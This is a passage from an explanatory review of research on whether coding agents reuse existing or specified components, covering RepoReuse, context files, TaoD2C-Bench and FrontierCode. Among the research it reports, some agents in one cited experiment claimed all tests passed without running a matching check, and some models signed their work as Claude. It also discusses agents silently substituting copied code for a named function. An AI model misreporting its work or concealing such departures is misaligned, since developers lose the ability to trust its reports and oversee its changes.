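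Following the files barely improved the results. Files written by developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, and files written by a model lowered it by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other. All three changes could be due to chance. The model-written files raised costs by 20 and 23 percent, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19 percent. Agents ran more tests and read more files. GPT-5.2 spent about 20 percent more tokens on reasoning when it had a developer's file, which fits Gloaguen and colleagues' suggestion that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder.

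An instruction to use a component can still be useful even if it doesn't change how often the code passes, because changing how the agent writes code may be exactly what the maintainers wanted.

Descriptions of the project had less effect than instructions to use a tool. Eight of the twelve developer-written files contained an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all the files written by three of the four models. Yet agents needed about as many steps with these files as without them to reach a file that the accepted solution had changed, and GPT-5.1 mini needed more. It repeatedly searched for context files and reread them, although their text was already in its prompt. A line such as "`billing/` contains the money functions" may therefore do little, while "format all money with `format_currency`" is more likely to affect what the agent does.

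### When a departure is justified

Sometimes the instruction is wrong. Suppose the billing program gains customers in Japan. The yen has no cents, so the program would format an invoice for 500 yen with `format_currency(500)`, which prints `$5.00`. A developer who wrote "format all money with `format_currency`" when every customer paid in dollars wouldn't want that. A component can also be broken, scheduled for removal, or missing because someone renamed it.

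As in the earlier case of faulty refunds, a model that notices the problem can ask what to do. If nobody is there to answer, it can write a separate function for yen and explain in its final message that `format_currency` handles only dollars. It could also add a currency setting to the shared function, but this affects every other caller and goes beyond the request, so it should probably ask first. Calling the function as instructed and reporting that the output is wrong is safe only if the invoice won't go to a customer before someone reads the report.

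The model could write exactly the same yen function without explaining why, but the developer would then go on assuming that every price goes through `format_currency`. With an explanation, the developer would know that there are now two functions to maintain and might decide to merge them. The model may also be wrong about the problem. Perhaps another part of the program converts all amounts to dollars first, and the developer can point this out only if the model gives its reason.

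In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, including when they should depart from their instructions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions, while remaining faithful to those intentions and to human oversight.

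A model might take this as a reason to ignore a component, reasoning that the developer really wants a correct price on the invoice and that the choice of function is incidental. The Spec addresses this danger in a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to the passage, purely literal obedience fails in cases people did not anticipate, but a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgment with its own. The model may raise a consideration the person has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

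Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec in which a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and should instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. A coding agent that can't use the specified component is in a similar position, and by the same reasoning it should report the obstacle instead of delivering working code that conceals it.

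In another example, a user has given the model a standing rule to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they confirm. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, because the rule was never meant for that. Likewise, an agent whose context file requires `format_currency` should ask before following a request to print an invoice total some other way. It needn't ask when the request is for a spreadsheet of plain numbers that another program will read.

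Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec's value of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about what the model does. The model would plainly violate this if it claimed in its final message to have used `format_currency` when the code contains a copy. Not mentioning the substitution is less clear-cut, but a developer who gave an explicit instruction would reasonably take silence to mean that the model had followed it.

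The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges its models don't fully meet it yet. The Spec therefore provides a standard for judging a departure, but it doesn't show how often models depart openly.

Most compliance rates don't measure whether the model disclosed that it departed from the instruction. A model that explains why `format_currency` can't print yen gets the same score as one that copies the function without saying so. Researchers could record whether the final message mentioned the departure, but they would have to check the message against the code because it can be false. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, some agents wrote that all tests passed without having run a matching check. In the same experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes disclosed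 the use of AI by signing their work as Claude.

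## Whether models reuse a component they have already read

Suppose an agent opens `billing/money.py`, reads `format_currency` and then writes its own formatting expression. Incomplete search can't explain this, because the agent found the function. If this happens often, better search tools won't fix the problem, and it supports the view that models prefer to write their own code. If agents nearly always call the functions they have read, that view is hard to defend.

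The most direct evidence comes from RepoReuse, a benchmark Ma and colleagues published in September 2026. It records which functions an agent reads and which ones its code then calls.

### The experiment

RepoReuse has 75 chains of five tasks, set in five established Python libraries, including seaborn, which draws statistical charts. In each task, the agent has to write one new file with a few functions. The files stay in the project, so an agent starting the fifth task has the four earlier files available, including any that failed their tests.

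The researchers ran four models in two harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the second of which lets a model act only through shell commands. The eight combinations completed 3,000 tasks in total. Every task began in a fresh session with no record of earlier conversations, so an agent encountered its own earlier functions much as it would encounter someone else's code.

Language models helped build the tasks. One model followed calls through a library and picked out a small set of related functions. A model then wrote a task that depended on those functions, along with a reference solution that had to call them. The researchers ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs for the tests. They also deleted the library's own tests and version history, which could have given agents a shortcut.

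The reference solutions call both functions the agent wrote in earlier tasks and the library's original functions. From the second task on, the prompt lists the location, parameters, return value and behavior of each function the agent wrote, and adds, "You are encouraged to reuse their public interfaces." The prompt never names the library's original functions, so only the results for the agent's own functions show how the agent responds to this gentle instruction.

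### Three measures

For each group, take the functions that the reference solution calls as the ones the agent should have used:

```
T = functions in the group that the reference solution calls
R = functions of which the agent viewed at least one line
U = functions that the agent's new code calls

recall     = |R ∩ T| / |T|
reuse rate = |U ∩ T| / |T|
```

The third measure concerns duplication. It uses the rule described earlier, by which new code re-implements a function if it doesn't call that function but does call at least 80 percent of the three or more functions it relies on:

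```
duplicated-chain rate after task t =
    chains with a re-implementation in tasks 1 to t / all chains
```

Suppose that the billing program were one of the projects, and that the fourth task asked for a function `monthly_statement`. The reference solution calls four existing functions, and the agent treats them as follows:

| Function | Group | Agent viewed it | New code calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
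| `load_invoices` | agent's own | yes | yes |
| `total_due` | agent's own | yes | yes |
| `overdue_invoices` | agent's own | yes | no |
| `format_currency` | project's | no | no |

For the agent's own functions, recall is 100 percent (3/3) and the reuse rate is 67 percent (2/3). Both are zero for the project's functions.

The checker decides whether the agent re-implemented `overdue_invoices` by looking at what that function calls. Suppose `overdue_invoices` calls `parse_date`, `today`, `add_days`, `is_paid` and `sort_by_date`. The new code calls the first four directly, so the overlap is exactly 80 percent, and the function counts as re-implemented. The chain then counts as duplicated from the fourth task onward.

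If the agent had compared the dates without `add_days`, the overlap would have been 60 percent and the checker would have found nothing, even though the new code would still have done the same job. The duplicated-chain rate therefore probably understates the amount of logic that agents copy.

### What agents did with their own functions

As mentioned earlier, agents viewed nearly all of these functions but left many of them out of the new code. The same happened with every model and harness:

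| Model | Harness | Recall | Reuse rate, all tasks | Reuse rate, task 2 | Reuse rate, task 5 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | OpenCode | 98.9% | 86.4% | 93.6% | 83.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | mini-SWE-agent | 99.9% | 84.2% | 92.2% | 79.3% | 66.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 99.9% | 73.7% | 83.1% | 69.5% | 44.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 99.2% | 71.7% | 80.9% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
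| GPT-5.6 Terra | mini-SWE-agent | 99.6% | 71.1% | 77.1% | 69.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | OpenCode | 99.7% | 67.8% | 82.9% | 58.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | mini-SWE-agent | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenCode | 100.0% | 67.0% | 77.1% | 65.3% | 44.5% |

Models rarely left out a function because they had failed to find it. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode left 13.6 percent of the functions out of its code. Functions it had never viewed accounted for at most 1.1 percentage points of that, so it had seen at least nine in ten of the functions it left out. In the other seven combinations of model and harness, the model had seen at least 97 percent of the functions it left out. Changing the harness changed a model's reuse rate by at most about 4 percentage points, while rates differed by nearly 20 points between models.

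An agent counts as having "viewed" a function even if it saw only the first line. But the prompt had already described what each function does and where it is, so that line and the description should be enough to call it.

Agents probably didn't fail to reuse functions mainly because they lost track of code they had already read, since the sessions were short. On average, agents viewed between about 480 and 1,270 lines per task, perhaps 5,000 to 15,000 tokens of code. Models do sometimes make mistakes at that length when the input is full of similar material, so this could still have happened, but it is much less likely than in a session of several hundred thousand tokens.

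*ContextBench* offers an independent sign of the same gap. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to declare which code it considered essential. The benchmark's *usage drop* measures how much of the relevant code the agent had viewed was missing from that declaration. It was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. These are 2025 models, and the measure relies on the agents' own accounts of what they used. It also covers code that an agent needed only to understand, so it doesn't show that the agents rewrote anything.

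### The decline from task to task

The rate at which agents reused their own functions, averaged over the eight combinations, fell from 83.9 percent in the second task to 69.1 percent in the fifth. It fell in every combination, by 8 to 24 percentage points. Each task started a new session, so this differs from the decline within a session that McMillan found for marker comments.

Something else must differ between the second task and the fifth. The list of earlier functions covers one file in the second task and four in the fifth, so any one function is easier to overlook in the fifth. The later tasks may also be harder or offer more functions to call. Because Ma and colleagues ran each chain in a fixed order, the effect of the longer list can't be separated from the effect of the tasks themselves.

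The share of chains containing a re-implementation rose much more steeply, from 13.8 percent after the first task to 50.8 percent after the fifth. This looks like rapid deterioration, but the measure is cumulative. Once a chain contains a re-implementation, it stays in the count. Suppose that agents never got any worse, and that every task carried the same 13.8 percent risk:

```
chains still clean after five tasks = (1 − 0.138)^5 ≈ 0.48
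chains with a re-implementation     = 1 − 0.48      ≈ 52 percent
```

That is almost exactly the observed figure. Some combinations differ from their predictions, with DeepSeek-v4.1-flash ending below and GPT-5.6 Terra above, but on average a steady rate is enough to explain the rise. The result is just as unwelcome for a maintainer, since half of the projects contain duplicated logic after only five tasks. But the falling reuse rate is much better evidence that agents reuse less over time than the rising number of duplicated chains.

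### What agents did with the project's functions

With the project's unnamed functions, agents did stop looking, and their recall fell by more than half between the first task and the fifth. But reuse barely changed, falling from an average of 64.5 percent to 61.2 percent.

By the fifth task, agents were calling many project functions whose code they hadn't opened in that session. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents saw these functions being called in their own earlier files and copied the calls. That is plausible, since an agent can learn a function's name and how to call it from a file that uses it, without opening the function itself. The models may also remember some functions from training because seaborn is a popular public library, an advantage they wouldn't have with a company's private code.

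This weakens the simplest version of the search explanation. The share of functions an agent opens is not a strict upper limit on the share it can reuse, because seeing a call to a function elsewhere may be enough for the agent to reuse it.

### Three kinds of note

Ma and colleagues also varied what the prompt told the agent about its earlier work. They did this with one combination only, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, and ran all 75 chains under three settings:

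- **No note.** The prompt didn't mention the earlier tasks.
- **Interface list.** The prompt contained the standard list of functions with the encouragement to reuse them.
- **Full source.** The prompt contained the complete text of every file the agent had submitted earlier.

The earlier files stayed in the project under all three settings, so the agent could import from them every time.

| Note | Reuse of own functions, all tasks | Task 2 | Task 5 | Duplicated chains after task 5 | Tasks solved |
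|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 34.2% | 32.1% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| Interface list | 67.8% | 82.9% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| Full source | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.1% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

Giving the agent the interface list more than doubled reuse, while giving it the full source code led to no more reuse than telling it nothing. Neither had much effect on how many tasks the agent solved.

The prompts were identical for the first task, so the differences after it give a rough idea of how much chance contributes. The duplicated-chain rate at that point ranged from 17.3 to 22.7 percent. A five-point gap, such as the one between no note and full source after the fifth task, may therefore be due to chance. The 20-point gap between no note and the interface list is harder to attribute to chance.

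The two low reuse rates probably have different causes. Without a note, the agent may have missed useful functions because its search was incomplete, which could explain much of why the rate was only 30.0 percent. With the full source and file paths in the prompt, it didn't need to search for functions or work out where to import them from, but it still called only 29.2 percent of those it should have called. This is the strongest single result supporting the view that models tend to write their own code even when the existing code is in the prompt.

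With the interface list, the agent opened 13.5 files per task, compared with 27.7 without a note. It also called fewer of the project's own functions, 50.5 percent against 58.9. An agent given a list of some components apparently searches less for the others. In this experiment, the gain of about 38 points on one group still outweighed the loss of about 8 on the other.

### Information and encouragement

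The experiment can't establish that a short list works better than full code, because the two notes also presented their content differently. The interface list came with encouragement to reuse the functions. The source note only stated that the agent had submitted these files in earlier rounds and gave their lengths in bytes and checksums, so it looks more like an archive record than a suggestion.

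The prompts in all three settings included a general request to reuse existing modules where it makes sense. So the agent with the full source had some encouragement to reuse code, but none specific to the functions in question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two factors.

The difference between the two notes is the sum of two effects:

```
list with encouragement − source without encouragement
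  = 67.8 − 29.2 = 38.6 points

  = (list with encouragement − list without encouragement)
  + (list without encouragement − source without encouragement)
```

The first bracket is the effect of encouragement, and the second is the effect of the note's form. Nobody has measured the reuse rate with a list but no encouragement. If that rate were 65 percent, the note's form would explain nearly all of the difference, whereas a rate of 32 percent would mean that encouragement explained nearly all of it.

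*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence that the form in which information is given matters. It tested coding agents that were given information about a related problem an agent had already worked on. On 99 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26.3 percent without help, 27.3 percent with the full record of the earlier session (about 25,600 tokens on average), and 34.3 percent with only the closing summary of that session (about 217 tokens).

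The summary and the full record differ by only seven problems, which could easily be chance. The summaries also helped only when the researchers had selected the right one. When the agent had to choose from a pool of summaries, it solved 22.2 percent of the problems, fewer than with no help. Zhu and colleagues counted solved problems, not reused code, so a summary may have helped by pointing to the cause of a bug.

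Length alone is also a poor explanation for the RepoReuse result. In the second task, the source note contained just one earlier file, yet the agent reused only 29.6 percent of that file's functions. By the fifth task, the note contained up to four files and the rate was almost the same, at 29.1 percent. If the agent had missed functions because the note was long, reuse should have started higher and dropped as the note grew. The 29 percent may be a floor, made up of functions so convenient that the agent calls them whatever the prompt contains. Even then, a single file should not have been long enough to reduce reuse to that level.

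Another possibility is that models imitate the source code in a prompt rather than reuse it. A model that sees the body of a function can continue the same pattern in its new file, whereas a list of interfaces contains no function bodies to copy. This may also have happened in HumanExtension. It would be a form of the preference explanation, and it would predict low reuse with full source even if the prompt encouraged reuse.

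### Other reasons to leave a function out

An agent that has read a function may have a good reason not to call it. In RepoReuse, the most obvious is that the function doesn't work. Qwen3.7-plus solved only about 30 percent of its tasks, so most of its earlier files contained at least one error. The instructions also told agents not to modify existing files, so an agent that noticed a mistake in `overdue_invoices` could not repair it. Writing a correct version in the new file would have been sensible.

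This could account for some of the missing reuse, and it would fit the fact that DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, which wrote the most correct code, also reused the most. But it can't explain the effect of the notes. The same model wrote the earlier files under all three settings and solved about as many tasks in each, so its old functions were presumably about equally reliable. Yet it called more than twice as many of them when the prompt listed them and encouraged their use.

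Another weakness, shared with RepoExec, is the reliance on a single reference solution. Here a model wrote that solution and was told to build on particular functions that another good solution might not need. *ContextBench* checked for a similar problem by examining 82 bug reports that each had two working fixes, and found that the code needed for the two fixes was about 95 percent the same. This is mildly reassuring, but a bug fix has to change particular lines of existing code, while a new file leaves a programmer much more freedom. Ma and colleagues' reuse rates are best for comparing settings, since every setting uses the same reference solutions.

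The model may also lack the skill to use what it has read. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on two Python libraries too new for them to know well. The prompt described every library function the task required and stated that these were all the functions needed. On average, the models called only 46.9 percent of the required functions in one library and 52.6 percent in the other.

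More than nine in ten solutions called the library at least once, so the models weren't avoiding the libraries. In one example, the task was to multiply every element of an array by a number, which required converting the input with `asarray` before passing it to `multiply`. The model called `multiply` on the raw input, and the program crashed. The model apparently didn't understand that the conversion was necessary, since it hadn't written its own code to replace `asarray` either.

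The researchers then trained the models on thousands of automatically generated programs that used each library. Afterwards, with no descriptions in the prompt, the models called 62.2 and 55.7 percent of the required functions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have to learn how to use a library and that showing them its documentation isn't enough. But the training could instead have changed the models' preferences, because seeing thousands of examples full of calls to a library makes a model more likely to produce such calls.

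Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the results in RepoReuse. Its models are much stronger, and each model had written the functions itself. Most importantly, Qwen3.7-plus called 67.8 percent of the functions when it had the interface list, so inability can't explain why it called only 29.2 percent when it had their full source.

Together, the results also make a fixed preference for new code unlikely. A short note moved one model from mostly rewriting existing functions to mostly calling them. It remains plausible that models write new code by default, but that a modest amount of text in the prompt can often overturn this. RepoReuse didn't vary how any model was trained, so it offers no evidence on whether training produced that default.

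### An experiment that would separate the causes

The simplest improvement would be to cross the two factors that Ma and colleagues varied together. Researchers would run the interface list and the full source each with and without the same sentence of encouragement, placed at the same point in the prompt. The competing explanations predict different results. The percentages below are rough, and simply reuse the two rates already observed:

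| Note | Observed so far | If only encouragement matters | If only the form of the note matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, encouraged | 67.8% | about 68% | about 68% |
| List, not encouraged | not tested | about 29% | about 68% |
| Source, encouraged | not tested | about 68% | about 29% |
| Source, not encouraged | 29.2% | about 29% | about 29% |

Both factors probably contribute, and they might reinforce each other. A fifth setting with the encouragement but neither the list nor the source would show whether an agent can find its earlier functions once it has a reason to look. The general request to reuse existing modules would have to appear in all five settings or in none.

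The experiment should also start every session from the same project, with correct versions of the earlier functions. An agent would then have no faulty code to avoid, and its choices in one task couldn't affect the next. Researchers could present the same task with one earlier file or with four, which would show whether the longer list causes the decline. They would need to test several models, because nobody knows whether the effect of the notes extends beyond Qwen3.7-plus.

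To test whether agents lose track of what they have read, the harness could repeat the note just before the agent writes its file in half of the sessions. If agents leave functions out because the earlier text has lost its influence, the repetition should recover much of the missing reuse. Repeating a bare list should help less if the cause is that new code is the more probable continuation. The experiment must use the notes without encouragement, since repeating an encouraging sentence would also strengthen the instruction.

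## Whether naming the component is enough

The interface list in RepoReuse more than doubled reuse, although it only encouraged the agent to call the listed functions. A developer can instead state exactly which component to use and where. If unclear instructions were the whole problem, the agent should then almost always comply.

### Web pages with every component specified

TaoD2C-Bench, a web-page benchmark that Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most direct test of this. The researchers collected 2,861 designs from 17 commercial platforms. Two senior engineers marked which library component each part of a page needs, the component's *properties* (settings), which elements belong together, and how to align and position them. A third expert reviewed all the designs, and the work took 18 months.

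Eight models worked on 421 of these designs, 152 for business users and 269 for consumers. Each model did three tasks:

- **T1, build the page.** The model receives an image of the design, data on each of its layers and the library's documentation, and writes the code.
- **T2, work out the requirements.** The model receives the same material and lists the components and layout rules the page needs, without writing code.
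- **T3, build the page with the requirements supplied.** The model receives everything from T1 plus the engineers' annotations, with an instruction to implement them.

Comparing T3 with T1 therefore shows how much it helps to specify the components.

To score the code, a program renders the page in a browser and compares its components with the required ones. A component matches if it has the right type and covers nearly the same area as in the design. The score is an *F1*, which combines two shares:

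```
precision = matched components / library components on the page
recall    = matched components / required components
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If a design requires ten components and the model's page contains eight, six of which match, precision is 75 percent, recall is 60 percent and F1 is 67 percent. The full formula also allows for optional components, but only 21 of the 7,997 annotated components are optional.

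| Model | Type, T1 | Type, T3 | Properties, T1 | Properties, T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.74 | 85.80 | 36.87 | 75.11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62.07 | 82.08 | 38.03 | 67.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.47 | 81.72 | 44.25 | 66.19 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 61.77 | 79.99 | 38.83 | 63.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.25 | 79.42 | 41.56 | 64.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.89 | 78.08 | 40.37 | 63.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.19 | 75.75 | 40.29 | 61.44 |
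| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.60 | 42.83 | 17.34 | 29.48 |
| Average | 57.37 | 75.71 | 37.19 | 61.43 |

Every model did much better with the annotations. On average, the annotations closed 43 percent of the gap between the T1 score for component type and a perfect score, and 66 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average score for visual similarity to the design rose by only 0.18 points out of 100, so the models apparently built much the same pages from more suitable components.

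So a good part of the failure in T1 came from not knowing which component the engineers wanted. The T2 results support this, since the models averaged only 58.01 for identifying components even when they had no code to write. T2 uses a different matching rule, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for code, but the models clearly found identifying components difficult.

### What the remaining errors could be

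GPT-5.6 Terra fell 18 points short of a perfect score for component type even when every component was specified. Shi and colleagues don't count each kind of error separately, but their scores set an upper limit on how often a model could have disregarded a requirement.

A lookalike that a model builds by hand from plain page elements lowers recall but not precision, because the scorer skips plain containers. If all of Terra's errors were of this kind, its precision would be 1 and its recall would follow from its F1:

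```
recall = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.8172 / 1.1828 ≈ 0.69
```

Terra therefore disregarded at most 31 percent of the required components. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the limit is 25 percent. The true figures could be far lower, because a model can also lose points by putting the right component in slightly the wrong place. The shared area of the two positions must be at least 70 percent of their combined area. Suppose that a button is 100 pixels wide and 40 tall, and that the model places it 8 pixels too low:

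```
shared area   = 100 × 32              = 3,200
combined area = 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,200 = 4,800
overlap       = 3,200 / 4,800         ≈ 0.67
```

If a model uses the component the engineers asked for but puts it in the wrong place, it gets no credit. The scorer counts the error twice, as a missing component and as an extra one. It corrects for a shift of the whole page, but not for a single misplaced button. Alignment and positioning were the models' weakest areas in T3, so such cases may well be common.

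Another possible cause is the difficulty of the task. An average test page has about 52 requirements, counting components, groups, alignment and positions, and the model has to satisfy them all in one piece of code. Qwen3-VL-235B probably lacked the skill to do this. In T2 it identified components almost as well as the other models, scoring 53.25 when they scored between 57 and 60. But in T3 it scored only 42.83 for component type, and its pages looked much less like the designs than those of any other model. If it had the skill and was just building its own parts instead of using the existing components, its pages should have looked more like the designs.

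In T3, seven of the eight models scored higher for component type on business pages than on consumer pages. Terra, for example, scored 85.05 on business pages and 75.56 on consumer pages. The annotations were equally explicit for both, so clarity can't explain the difference. Consumer pages contain more images and decoration, which could make components harder to place or make a model more likely to build its own.

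Misplacement explains wrong properties less well, because the scorer checks properties only on components that match. Terra set the properties correctly on about four in five of the components it matched if unmatched components count against the property score, and on about two in three if they don't. Either way, it often got a setting wrong on the right component, even though the annotations supplied the correct value.

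Researchers could separate most of these causes without running the models again by searching each page's code for the required component type, regardless of position. If the annotations call for a switch and the code contains no switch from the library, the model has substituted something else. If the code contains one, the model probably put it in the wrong place. Publishing precision and recall separately would also help, since many handmade lookalikes would produce high precision with low recall.

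Misplacement and difficulty could plausibly explain most of the remaining gap in the better models. Using `format_currency` for one price is also far simpler than meeting 52 requirements on a page, and it involves no pixel measurement. So the T3 scores probably understate how well these models would follow such a request.

### Explicit rules in real projects

Writing a web page in one go differs from everyday work, in which an agent changes a project many times under the same context file. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked for evidence of compliance in 268 public projects. They matched 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made while those versions were in use.

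The researchers turned the rules into automatic checks in three steps:

1. **Select the instructions.** A small language model found 14,902 candidates and kept 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and left a trace in the files. It dropped rules such as "run the linter", because nothing in the code shows whether the agent ran it.
2. **Write the checks.** For each instruction, another model wrote ten scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, each pair with one commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script passed mostly the same pairs. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.
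3. **Apply them.** The researchers ran each script on the commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had any such commit, and these produced 18,594 verdicts.

The first step removed most of the vague instructions. If poor wording were the main cause of failure, compliance with the rest should have been high.

The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8 percent, but the median was 100 percent. Agents followed 54.4 percent of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3 percent in none, and 8.3 percent in some. Part of this split arises because the median instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, for which the rate can only be 0 or 100 percent.

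The split remains when there is more evidence, however. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2 percent either always or never. Suppose instead that agents had a 60 percent chance of following any instruction in any commit, independently each time. The share of instructions with five commits that they would follow always or never is:

```
always + never = 0.6^5 + 0.4^5 ≈ 0.09
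```

Chance variation from one commit to the next can't explain the pattern, because it would put only 9 percent at the extremes. If the measurements are right, whether an agent complies depends mostly on the particular rule and project. In that case, a developer whose agent breaks a rule in the first few commits can expect it to keep breaking that rule.

### Faulty checks

The measurements are the weak point, because a faulty script can also give the same verdict every time. Voria and colleagues read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3 percent) checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction as the rule.

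A script that checks a rule about components could easily fail a commit wrongly. Suppose the context file contains the line "Format values with our helpers, for instance `format_currency`." The script might require a call to `format_currency` in every changed Python file, and so fail a commit that only touched a date function. The researchers decided whether an instruction was relevant to a commit mainly by file type, so they would not have excluded that commit.

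Other scripts were too lenient. On commits with no relevant files, 62.3 percent of the accepted scripts still reported compliance. The file-type filter removes such commits, but a lenient script can still approve a Python commit unrelated to its rule. The scripts also checked each changed file in its entirety, so an old violation could count against an agent that hadn't introduced it.

If the share of faulty scripts in the sample holds for all 2,053 instructions, about 590 of them had an unreliable check. If every faulty script were too strict and always reported a violation, these would account for most of the 766 instructions (37.3 percent) that agents apparently never followed. That is unlikely, since many scripts were too lenient, but it shows how uncertain the 37.3 percent is. Voria and colleagues describe their rate of non-compliance as a minimum, which would be right if the faulty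 scripts were all too lenient. But they also acknowledge that strict scripts inflate the rate and that they can't tell which effect is larger.

### Differences between rules and agents

Compliance varied by the subject of the instruction. The table shows the categories with at least 40 instructions:

| Category | Instructions | Average compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
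| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing, and this was the only difference that held up however much evidence the researchers required per instruction. The low figure for development process, which covers things like commit messages and branches, may be real, but it is based on few instructions with more than a handful of commits.

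A rule such as "format all money with `format_currency`" would probably count as an implementation detail, though it might count as architecture, where the average was much lower. Voria and colleagues give no example of a rule that requires a library or an existing function and don't report such rules separately, so the 63.6 percent is an average over many kinds of coding rule, such as naming conventions.

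Copilot's commits complied with 66.0 percent of their instructions on average, compared with 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for Codex. The difference between Copilot and Claude Code persisted when the researchers required more commits per instruction. But each agent worked in different projects with different rules, so its score may reflect what its users asked for, and the researchers rightly present the result as an association. They used existing collections of context files and commits. The files come from a 2025 study, so many of these agents presumably ran on models that developers have since replaced.

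The study didn't include projects that lacked a given rule for comparison, so agents may have followed some rules only out of habit, as GPT-5.5 apparently did when it ran required checks. Habit could also partly explain why agents always follow some rules and never follow others. If models prefer familiar code, they might follow the rules that match their habits and break the ones that don't.

### A named function called only once

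A model can also use a function as instructed and still leave part of the work outside it. An example comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the grading criteria, which are meant to measure whether they would accept the code. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the criteria designated as *blockers*.

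One task concerns a project written in C++. The model must write a function called `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to the standard error output, and then use it for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled them like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Use it only with older schemas.\n";
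```

The first line goes through the named function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and the second goes straight to `std::cerr`, the standard error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will go there. This is the same problem as with the copied price formatter. The maintainers made it a blocker, so an otherwise perfect solution would score zero.

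Counting calls would not detect this failure, because the model does call the function for every warning. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` again for the second line would print "warning:" in the middle of the message, so avoiding a second call isn't clearly disobedience. The better solution is to join all the lines into one call, which the request implies but doesn't state. The model had also just written the function, so the example shows incomplete use of a named function, not neglect of one that already existed.

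The developer could have prevented this failure by adding "send every line of a warning through a single call" to the instructions, which partly supports the view that unclear instructions are at fault. But a developer would have to foresee the mistake to forbid it, and instructions that anticipated every such mistake could easily become longer than the code.

### The strongest current models

None of the models discussed so far in this section is among the strongest available in late 2026, but FrontierCode covers some that are. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, has larger tasks and stricter design criteria. On it, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1 percent, up from 32.4 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and that Gemini 4 Carbon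 scored 41.1 percent.

Newer models are getting better at writing code that maintainers would accept, but these scores don't show whether they also ignore specified components less often. Each score is a weighted total of many criteria, and a solution that fails a blocker gets zero. The criteria include adherence to a project's conventions, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes of the previous version, but also correctness, side effects on other code and style. A model could gain 17 points by fixing more bugs without changing how it treats existing functions.

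FrontierCode's task descriptions are also deliberately short, so the model has to work out what the maintainer wants. Cognition reports that models still struggle to "respect unstated constraints". That is a reason to name the component, but it doesn't show what models do once a developer has named it.

*Repository-Level Maintainability Benchmark* comes a little closer, because reuse is one of the qualities it tests. It has 21 cases built around C++ projects, with automatic checks of how the code is organized. The best of 23 configurations passed 57.1 percent of the cases, and the average was 36.2 percent. The pass rate was 20.6 percent on tasks with several steps, compared with 53.5 percent on small ones. Controlling dependencies and dividing work between parts of the code caused the most failures, so reuse apparently wasn't the main difficulty. These overall rates don't isolate cases where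 a developer named the component.

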